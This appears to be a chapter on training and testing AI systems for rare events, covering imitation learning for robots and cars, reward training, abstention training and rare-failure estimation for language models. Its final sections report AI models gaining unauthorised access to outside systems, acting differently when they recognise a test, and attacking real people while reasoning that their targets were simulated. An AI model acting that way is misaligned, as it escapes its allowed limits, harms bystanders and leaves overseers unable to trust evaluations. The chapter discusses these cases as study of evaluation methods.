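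If the expert can undo any mistake at once, $u$ is about 1. An error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps then adds about one wrong step, compared with 368 in the earlier example of a policy that never recovers. But nobody can undo a collision, and if one missed stop can spoil the rest of the drive, $u$ is as large as $T$ and DAgger's guarantee is no better than behaviour cloning's.

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. Policies trained only on a human expert's laps didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were very similar and showed no recoveries. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off.

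In a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. A policy cloned from it often got stuck right against an obstacle, where the program had never been. DAgger policies learned to get free. The best one, trained with the expert sharing control in the early rounds, travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, out of roughly 4,250. Sharing control may have kept the dataset from filling with near-identical frames of Mario stuck in one place.

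Both games suit DAgger because the learner's own mistakes create the situations it needs to learn about. But the learner's mistakes don't cause a child to run into the road. If this happens on one drive in 10,000, it will happen about that often on the learner's drives too. When it does, DAgger can label what to do after missing the first moment to brake, which ordinary demonstrations don't show, but it doesn't make the hazard more common.

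### Letting people take over

Labelling every situation is slow. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that a 30-second robot task with 20 actions a second needs 600 labels per attempt. People also often misjudge the right action when they can't feel its effect. Labelling can be dangerous too, because the robot keeps acting on its own decisions while the expert only labels them. A variant called HG-DAgger therefore lets a person watch the robot and take control when necessary. It trains on the person's actions and discards the robot's.

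Mandlekar and colleagues trained on both the operators' takeovers and the robot's own actions. Operators watched a simulated robot arm in a web browser and took over by holding a button on a phone and moving it. The team's method, intervention weighted regression (IWR), trains the policy on equal numbers of examples from the takeovers and from the robot's own control, regardless of the size of each set. This gives extra weight to the takeovers, which show both which moments were difficult and how to get through them.

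The arm had to thread a rod through a ring or put a pod into a coffee machine. Each operator started with 30 demonstrations, and each method then added the same amount of human control. The table shows success rates.

| Data added to the first 30 demonstrations | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| Takeovers only (HG-DAgger) | 75.3% | 69.6% |
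| Takeovers and robot control, unweighted | 74.7% | not tested |
| Takeovers and robot control, equal weight (IWR) | 87.3% | 87.5% |

These figures come from the best saved version of each policy, which inflates the results for every method. But IWR's advantage doesn't depend on better data, because applying it to the recordings collected with HG-DAgger raised success from 75.3% to 87.3% at threading and from 69.6% to 85.6% with the coffee machine.

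The experiments are weaker evidence about rare hazards, because all the tests were in simulation and every attempt included a difficult grasp and a difficult insertion, so operators had many chances to take over. Someone supervising a car may have only a second to notice a child and brake. The frames just before such a takeover show the policy failing to brake, and IWR trains on those as well. According to *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026), a method called Sirius gives less weight to the robot's actions before a takeover. The paper's own method, SeRA, replaces the robot's old actions with those a later, corrected policy would choose.

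Constant supervision also takes a lot of human time. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) notes that HG-DAgger needs one person to watch each robot. Its system requests help when the measured contact force differs from the predicted one, so one expert can supervise several robots. As Gao and colleagues describe it, ThriftyDAgger requests help in unfamiliar situations or when the task seems likely to fail. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a reward model that estimates task progress.

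All these triggers have to detect trouble, which the policy often can't do. A car that drives past a stopped school bus is making good progress, so a trigger based on progress might never call for help.

Another recent approach replaces the human expert with a program. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) first used rewards to train a teacher that was given the exact position of everything in a simple simulator. A student given only images then controlled every vehicle in the simulation, while the teacher labelled the situations that arose. Dangerous encounters that are very rare in human driving logs come up often in the simulation, without putting anyone at risk.

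On a more realistic driving test, the student scored 38.5 on average, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained on human driving. The improvement came almost entirely from medium-difficulty scenarios, where the score rose from 34.6 to 51.9. In the most extreme scenarios, it fell from 32.5 to 21.6. So more practice with dangerous encounters in a simplified world didn't guarantee better driving in the hardest cases.

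### Pushing the expert towards danger

A developer can also make hazards more common while the expert is in control. Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-GIL*, disturb the robot during data collection so that the expert has to demonstrate recoveries. If the expert chooses action $\pi_E(s)$ in state $s$, the robot carries out

$$\pi_E(s) + d(s),$$

but the dataset records only $\pi_E(s)$. The disturbance $d(s)$ imitates a mistake that the finished policy might make, and the recorded action is the expert's answer to it.

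The team chooses the disturbance with a value function $V(s)$, which measures how close the robot will come to failure from state $s$ if it steers as safely as possible against the worst disturbance. A negative value means the robot is no longer guaranteed to avoid failure. At each step, the system pushes the robot in the direction that lowers $V$ fastest, with a randomly chosen limit on the force so that the pushes don't always drive it to the edge of failure.

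A person used a game controller to fly a small drone among obstacles for a handful of demonstrations. The policy trained with ordinary behaviour cloning then crashed on 11 of 20 test flights, and the SAFE-GIL policy crashed on none of its 20. Half of each policy's flights went through obstacle arrangements that weren't in the demonstrations. In a simulation with a wheeled robot, random disturbances didn't reduce collisions, so the direction of the disturbance matters.

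Stronger disturbances made the policies safer but worse at the task. In the wheeled-robot simulation, raising the maximum disturbance from 20% to 60% of the steering range cut collisions from 19% to 7%, but the safe runs scored 6% worse on the task. In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing, a 30% disturbance barely helped, and the aircraft still left the runway in 63% of runs. A 50% disturbance reduced this to 11%. The team recommends 20–30% as the best compromise, but the taxiing result suggests that developers have to test the level for each task.

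Pushing a real machine towards an obstacle is risky, and the team acknowledges that an expert may fail to recover from a strong push. The developer also needs a model of how the robot moves and a definition of failure. More importantly for emergency stops, SAFE-GIL disturbs only the robot, so it can bring a drone close to a pillar but can't make a child appear on a road. Someone would have to stage that scene with a dummy or simulate it, and the policy might learn features of the artificial scene that are missing on a real road.

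Recordings of real violations are a safer source. In *OSIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) start with a large set of recordings of mixed safety and a small set known to be unsafe, such as cars running red lights. They train a cost model to give the unsafe recordings a higher total cost, using the Bradley-Terry formula also used for reward models. The policy then imitates the large set while avoiding actions with a high predicted cost.

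OSIL could suit behaviours that demonstrators often omit, such as stopping for school buses, because recordings of violations are plentiful. However, a recording of a violation shows only what to avoid. If few of the other recordings show cars stopping, the policy has little data on what to do instead, and the cost model has to score actions that are rare in its training data. Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on simulated robots with speed limits and navigation tasks, not on driving.

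### Rewarding safe outcomes

With rewards, nobody has to demonstrate the right action. The policy tries different actions, usually in a simulator, and learns from what happens. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined this with imitation in a study at Waymo. Their policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}}\log \pi(a \mid s).$$

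The first term is the total reward, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma < 1$, and the second is ordinary behaviour cloning with weight $\lambda$. Both terms guide the policy in situations that the demonstrations cover, but only the reward term guides it where there are no demonstrations.

The reward can be simple because imitation already teaches normal driving. The policy loses points only when it comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge, and it loses more the closer it gets.

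The team used more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. A classifier ranked the scenes by how likely Waymo's planning software was to have a collision or near miss in them. The table shows how often each policy trained on the hardest 10% of scenes collided or left the road, and how far it drove compared with the human.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered |
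|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The study's headline result is that the combined method had over 38% fewer failures on the hardest scenes than the better of the two imitation methods. But across all scenes, that imitation method failed slightly less often. The combined policy also covered 12% less distance than the human driver, although a small reward for progress recovered much of this without making it much less safe.

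The choice of training scenes also mattered. Behaviour cloning failed in 9.7% of the hardest scenes when trained on all scenes, and in 5.8% when trained on only the hardest tenth, a 41% drop without any reward signal. Training on only the hardest hundredth raised the failure rate back to 7.7%, presumably because the policy no longer saw enough ordinary driving.

The simulator replayed the other road users from recordings, so they couldn't react to the car. The team examined 40 failures of the combined method. In 15 of them, another vehicle hit the car after the car had left the recorded path. Some of those collisions might not happen with real drivers, who would brake. In another seven, the car strayed into a different lane or merged badly, which happened in none of the 40 failures examined for the better imitation method.

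A reward teaches only what it measures. The Waymo in Austin passed the school bus without hitting anything or leaving the road, so this reward would probably not have taught it to stay stopped, although the study doesn't describe the software in Waymo's robotaxis. To teach that, a developer would have to add a penalty for passing a stopped school bus and include such buses in the simulation.

### The curse of rarity

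Even with a correct reward, a model can learn slowly if the hazard is rare in training. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) shows that rare events make the training signal noisy as well as weak. As with the rare stop frames, most training batches may contain no hazard. Random variation between ordinary drives still changes the policy at every step, and these changes can outweigh what the policy learns from the occasional hazard.

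Let $X_i$ be the gradient from example $i$, and let $\rho$ be the share of examples that are safety-critical. Suppose the ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, because the policy already handles them or because the reward concerns only crashes. The developer can then set their gradients to zero without changing the expected result:

$$\hat\mu_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i, \qquad \hat\mu_{\text{critical}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\text{critical}} X_i.$$

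If critical and ordinary examples also have gradients of similar size, which is plausible early in training, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu_{\text{critical}}) \le \rho\,\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu_{\text{all}}).$$

If one example in 1,000 is critical, training only on the critical examples cuts the variance to a thousandth or less. Training on all the examples would take at least 1,000 times as many to reach the same precision.

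Deciding which examples are critical is hard. Liu and Feng warn that crashes alone are not enough, because the policy also has to learn from near misses. Not every moment before a crash is critical either, since the drive may have been ordinary until another car swerved. The ordinary examples also have to contribute nothing on average, which stops being true if the policy begins to forget ordinary driving. Waymo, for example, got a poor result when it cloned behaviour from only the hardest 1% of scenes.

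*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies the idea using dense reinforcement learning. The method starts simulations in critical states, deletes the uncritical states from each recorded sequence and joins the remaining ones together. The reward from a crash then passes directly from one critical moment back to the one before it. The paper uses this method to train a system that generates traffic for testing a car, so it provides no direct evidence that a driving policy learns to stop sooner this way.

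### Rewarding a model for not answering

Creating rare situations for a language model can be as simple as writing questions. *Abstain-R1*, by Liang, Zhai and Kang, used questions with no answer, such as maths questions about a variable that is never defined. The team first fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on 4,600 worked examples, then trained it with rewards on questions of which about 30% were unanswerable.

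On an unanswerable question, the model earned 0.3 points for writing "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. On an answerable one, it earned 1 point for the right answer, nothing for a wrong one, and lost 1 for "I don't know". Suppose the model gets 60% of answerable questions right and 80% of its explanations are correct. To earn the most points on average, it should decline when the question is more than 65% likely to be unanswerable. Without the penalty, the threshold would be 41%.

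After training, the model declined 68% of unanswerable questions, up from 9%, and correctly explained what was missing in 55%, up from 0.6%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 49% to 57%, while needless refusals rose only from 19% to 20%.

Learning to decline lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about ten percentage points, which the comparison with the original model doesn't show. When the team left the unanswerable questions out of training, the model reached 67.5% accuracy on answerable ones and needlessly declined only 0.5% of them, but it also declined just 4.4% of the unanswerable ones. The team didn't vary the 30% share, so a smaller share might have lowered accuracy less.

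Demonstrations and rewards taught different parts of the behaviour. With rewards alone, the model declined almost as often (65%), but its explanations were right for only 8.5% of unanswerable questions. It apparently needed the worked examples to learn what a good explanation looks like. On two sets of questions unlike those in training, refusals of unanswerable questions rose by only 9 and 10 percentage points. Part of the behaviour carried over, as it did when HiL-Bench rewarded a model for asking useful questions.

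### Teaching rules and reasons

Liu and Feng also suggest that a system might work out what to do in rare events from what it knows about ordinary ones. They note that people usually learn to drive with under 100 hours of training. Language models can attempt something similar because a developer can tell them a rule in words.

In 2024, OpenAI used a written safety policy to train models through a method called deliberative alignment. The developers gave a model the relevant part of the policy and had it reason about each request before answering. A second model, which also had the policy, filtered out poor responses. The developers then removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it had to recall the rules itself. Finally, they used the second model's judgements as rewards in further training. OpenAI reported that the trained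 models resisted more attempts to obtain harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests.

The method needs no human-written refusals, but it still requires training on many requests to which the policy applies. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model can learn good behaviour without examples of the situation in question. They trained older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, then put the models themselves into fictional dilemmas where they could misbehave. Misbehaviour fell to about zero, even though advising someone about a dilemma is quite different from being in one. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

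The team also trained models on cases that closely resembled the test. These models scored better on the test but did no better in separate audits of their behaviour. Perhaps they had learned to recognise that kind of scenario, whereas the advice had taught models reasons that apply elsewhere. A developer who trains on near-copies of a rare situation can't treat a good score on that situation as evidence of generally safer behaviour.

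Success on one test doesn't mean that such training usually carries over. In a December 2026 piece on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since the training on near-copies also generalised poorly. But the better result comes from older models and mainly from one test, so it is weak evidence that a model would, for example, escalate correctly in a medical emergency unlike any in its training.

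A model can also learn to apply a rule correctly without being able to tell when the rule applies. Similarly, the model described earlier did its cost calculations well but used invented probabilities.

Robots have the same difficulty when a developer enforces a rule outside the policy. SAFE-GIL tested a safety filter that takes control whenever the robot is about to reach a state from which it might not recover. The filter kept a simulated aircraft on the runway when it was given the aircraft's exact position. When the same filter had to estimate the position from camera images, it often detected the danger too late and was only slightly better than no filter, even with 10,000 extra training images.

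### Which methods still need the rare case?

Collecting new demonstrations is the most demanding option, because the hazard has to occur and an expert has to respond to it correctly. This is a serious obstacle for hazards such as the falling scooter. Crews seldom go around from unstable approaches, so asking pilots to label recordings might produce better data than copying the crews, because a reviewer can apply the procedure without the pressure to land. But if the reviewers share the crews' habits, their labels will also omit go-arounds that the procedure requires.

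Training with rewards doesn't require expert demonstrations, but the model still has to encounter the hazard. It suits cases where a simulator or a question writer can easily produce the situation and a program can check whether the outcome was good. The developer then has to test whether the behaviour carries over outside the simulator, and whether the reward misses harms that involve no collision, such as passing a stopped school bus.

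Teaching with rules and reasons relies on generalisation more than other methods do. It may require no training examples of the rare case, so it is attractive for situations that nobody can stage or has thought of. But a developer can't tell from the training results whether the model will apply a rule in those situations. Testing this still requires examples of the rare case, and they should differ from anything in the training data.

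## How can a behaviour be tested when the occasions for it are rare?

A developer can search records for the rare occasions, stage them, or simulate them more often than they happen and correct the results for the higher frequency. Any of these methods can show how often a system misses such occasions much sooner than waiting for them in ordinary use. But false alarms make up a different share of all alarms in a staged test than in ordinary use, and a system that recognises the test may behave differently.

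### Recall, precision and the base rate

In the earlier example of 100,000 frames, the policy that never stops is right 99.9% of the time, so average accuracy hides its failure. Recall and precision leave out the frames where the system correctly carried on. Recall is the share of occasions needing the rare action on which the system took it. Precision is the share of the system's rare actions that were needed. The policy that never stops has a recall of zero, while the one that stops in all 1,000 lookalike frames has a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. (ASK-F1, the score for agents' questions, combines the two measures.)

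Let $b$ be the base rate, $r$ the recall, and $f$ the share of all other frames in which the system raises a false alarm. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

Suppose a detector catches 95% of the frames that call for an emergency stop and raises false alarms on 1% of the rest. If 0.1% of frames call for a stop, then in 100,000 frames it catches 95 of the 100 stops but also raises 999 false alarms. Only about 9% of its 1,094 alarms are right. For half of them to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

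In a staged test with equal numbers of both kinds of frame, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. To estimate precision in use, a developer should therefore measure $r$ and $f$ in the test, then put the real base rate into the formula.

### How many clean occasions are enough?

Suppose a system fails on a share $p$ of the occasions that need the rare action, independently each time. The chance of no failures in $n$ occasions is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

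$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the behaviour doesn't fail in 300 occasions, that supports only the claim that its failure rate is below 1%. A single failure raises the bound to about 1.6%. At one occasion per 1,000 frames, collecting 300 occasions takes about 300,000 frames of ordinary use, or just over eight hours at ten frames a second.

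That count treats every stop frame as a separate occasion. If stops come in ten-second events of 100 frames each, 300,000 frames contain only three events, and collecting 300 events would take about 830 hours. Test questions may not be independent either. ChatGPT Health's 128 correct responses to textbook emergencies would put its failure rate below about 2.3% if they were independent, but they came from only four vignettes.

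A clean run also reveals little about rates far below $1/n$. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that random sampling can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$, because both almost always produce zero failures. Small rates matter when a system is heavily used. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, calculate that a model with a rate of one harmful output per million requests produces about one a day if it answers a million requests a day. Supporting an upper bound of one in a million would take three million independent requests with no failures.

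### Searching for rare occasions

Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset contains 4,021 difficult driving scenes, each 20 seconds long. Xu and colleagues checked their method for finding such scenes on 6.39 million miles of driving logs. They used automatic rules to search the logs' existing software-generated labels for events such as a cyclist losing control or an emergency vehicle blocking the road. The rules selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers kept 30% of those miles, leaving 0.03% of the total.

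The rules' precision was therefore 30%, but their recall is unknown because the reviewers saw only what the rules had selected. The rules probably also missed any hazard that the labelling software overlooked, and such hazards may be among the most useful to test.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a dataset of 20,000 clips in *nuReasoning*. They had a language model pick difficult scenes from the logs of Motional, another developer of self-driving cars, and experts confirmed 82% of its choices. The team kept a scene only if the unusual event changed what the car did, for instance by making it brake or yield. This rule removes unusual events that don't affect driving, but it would also remove a scene in which the car should have stopped and didn't react.

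Anthropic ran a similar two-stage search after Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an initial search had found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

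Finding all four incidents is weak evidence of high recall. By the same reasoning as the $3/n$ rule, a search with 47% recall would still find all four 5% of the time. The incidents also came from tests built by the same partner, so they may have been unusually alike. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how many cases its cheating detector missed by running it on examples people had found by hand. It treats the detector's counts as lower bounds.

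### Judging the response

Once developers have found a rare scene, they often score a driving model on it by measuring the average distance between the model's planned path and the path the recorded car took. This can mislead because a scene may have several safe responses. If the recorded driver braked for debris, a model that steers safely around it gets a large error. A path with a small error can also cause a collision if it passes slightly too close to a cyclist.

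Xu and colleagues therefore score a model against the three expert-rated paths described earlier. Each rated path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficient driving. Raters can deduct more if a path has several faults. Xu and colleagues then compare the model's path with each of them at three and five seconds ahead. The model gets a rated path's full score if its own path is close enough, and a rapidly shrinking share of that score if it is farther away. Only the best match counts, and the final score can't fall below 4.

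Across 19 submitted systems, the distance error and the expert-based score agreed only loosely. One system, WayNet, had one of the smallest distance errors but a lower expert-based score than most others.

The expert-based score can also hide a missed stop. At speeds of 11 metres a second (about 40 km/h) or more, a path counts as close if it is within 4 metres along the road after three seconds. A car that brakes a third of a second late could stop 3.7 metres too far forward and still get full marks, even if a pedestrian was standing there. The minimum score also hides failures. A system that scores 10 in 95% of scenes and drives into the hazard in the other 5% could average 9.7.

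Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, also score each of their 1,000 rare scenarios against several possible manoeuvres. They checked the method against a simulator in which the car's driving affects what happens next. Their score had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulator's driving score, compared with −0.45 for distance error, for which −1 would be perfect. The new score is therefore better, but it explains only about a third of the variation, and the check used recordings of only one driving system.

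The same study found that asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for testing it. The actions described in the model's reasoning differed from the path it planned in 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model.

### Making failures more common

Importance sampling tests a system on situations chosen to make failures more common, then weights the results to recover the failure rate in ordinary use. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$ in use and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. Then

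$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{failure}]\right],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a child runs into the road on one drive in 10,000, and a developer simulates this in half of 1,000 test drives. Each of those drives gets a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$. If the car fails to stop in 25 of them, the estimated failure rate is $25 \times 0.0002/1000$, or five per million drives. Ordinary sampling would need about five million drives to produce 25 failures. But if children run into the road twice as often as the developer assumed, the true failure rate is twice the estimate. The estimate also leaves out any failure that the test situations can't produce.

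Developers can test for rare failures without knowing in advance which situations cause them. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained an adversary to control the environment and make failures more frequent. In a small grid world where the policy failed about four times in 1,000, their method needed an average of 552 episodes to reach a stable estimate of the failure rate, compared with 19,306 for ordinary sampling.

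Wu and Hilton used importance sampling to estimate how likely language models with one to four layers were to output a particular token when given random text of a certain kind. The true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion inputs, ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,500 times, too few for random sampling to find most of these outputs even once. The best methods searched for inputs that made the token more likely, then weighted the results to correct for the search. These did better than methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity without needing an example of the output.

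Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that input searches often find no examples of the rarest outputs and so estimate their probability as zero. Their alternative splits a rare event into more likely stages. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. This method often beat the strongest existing method based on internal activity when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the existing method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Choosing an estimator therefore involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as choosing a decision threshold.

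A test with one response per request can miss much of a model's harmful behaviour. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them. When the team let its responses vary and sampled 10,000 per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests. The 74% doesn't mean that most responses were harmful, because a single harmful response was enough for a request to count.

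The team estimated the risk for each request by sampling responses from a less safe version of the model and weighting them by how likely the original was to produce them. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. Pernice and Aranguri report a 30-fold gain in efficiency on Qwen 3 4B with a related method. However, Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may not apply to another.

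### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use small tests to predict the worst request in a much larger set. They begin by estimating the probability $P$ that each test request produces the harmful behaviour, even if it usually doesn't. They convert each probability into a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln P)$. Let $Q(n)$ be the score that one request in $n$ exceeds. For many distributions, extreme-value theory predicts a straight line at the top end:

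$$\ln(1/n) = a\,Q(n) + b.$$

The team fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extends the line to larger $n$. Along this line, the exponent of the worst probability shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in requests. If the worst of 100 requests has a probability of $10^{-9}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-6}$, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast is then $10^{-4}$ for 10,000 requests and about one in 460 for 100,000.

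When the team used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which is easier to compute than the probability of any harmful answer.

The method also assumes that test requests come from the same distribution as requests in actual use. If users find a new way to ask, or a car starts operating in a new city, the line may no longer apply. Jones and colleagues didn't test such changes.

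### When a system recognises the test

A staged test may also fail to represent ordinary use because the model recognises it as a test. If a model is more careful when it identifies a likely test, passing every test supports a weaker claim than the $3/n$ rule implies. Suppose a model passes 300 tests but identifies 90% of them as likely tests. Only the other 30 results show how it behaves otherwise, and they support only the claim that its failure rate is below about 10%.

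A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently, though. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. The audits looked for signs in the model's internal activity that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. Such signs appeared in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, a developer can't correct the test results.

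Bad behaviour in a test should also count as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They recreated in simulation an AISI security test from July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.
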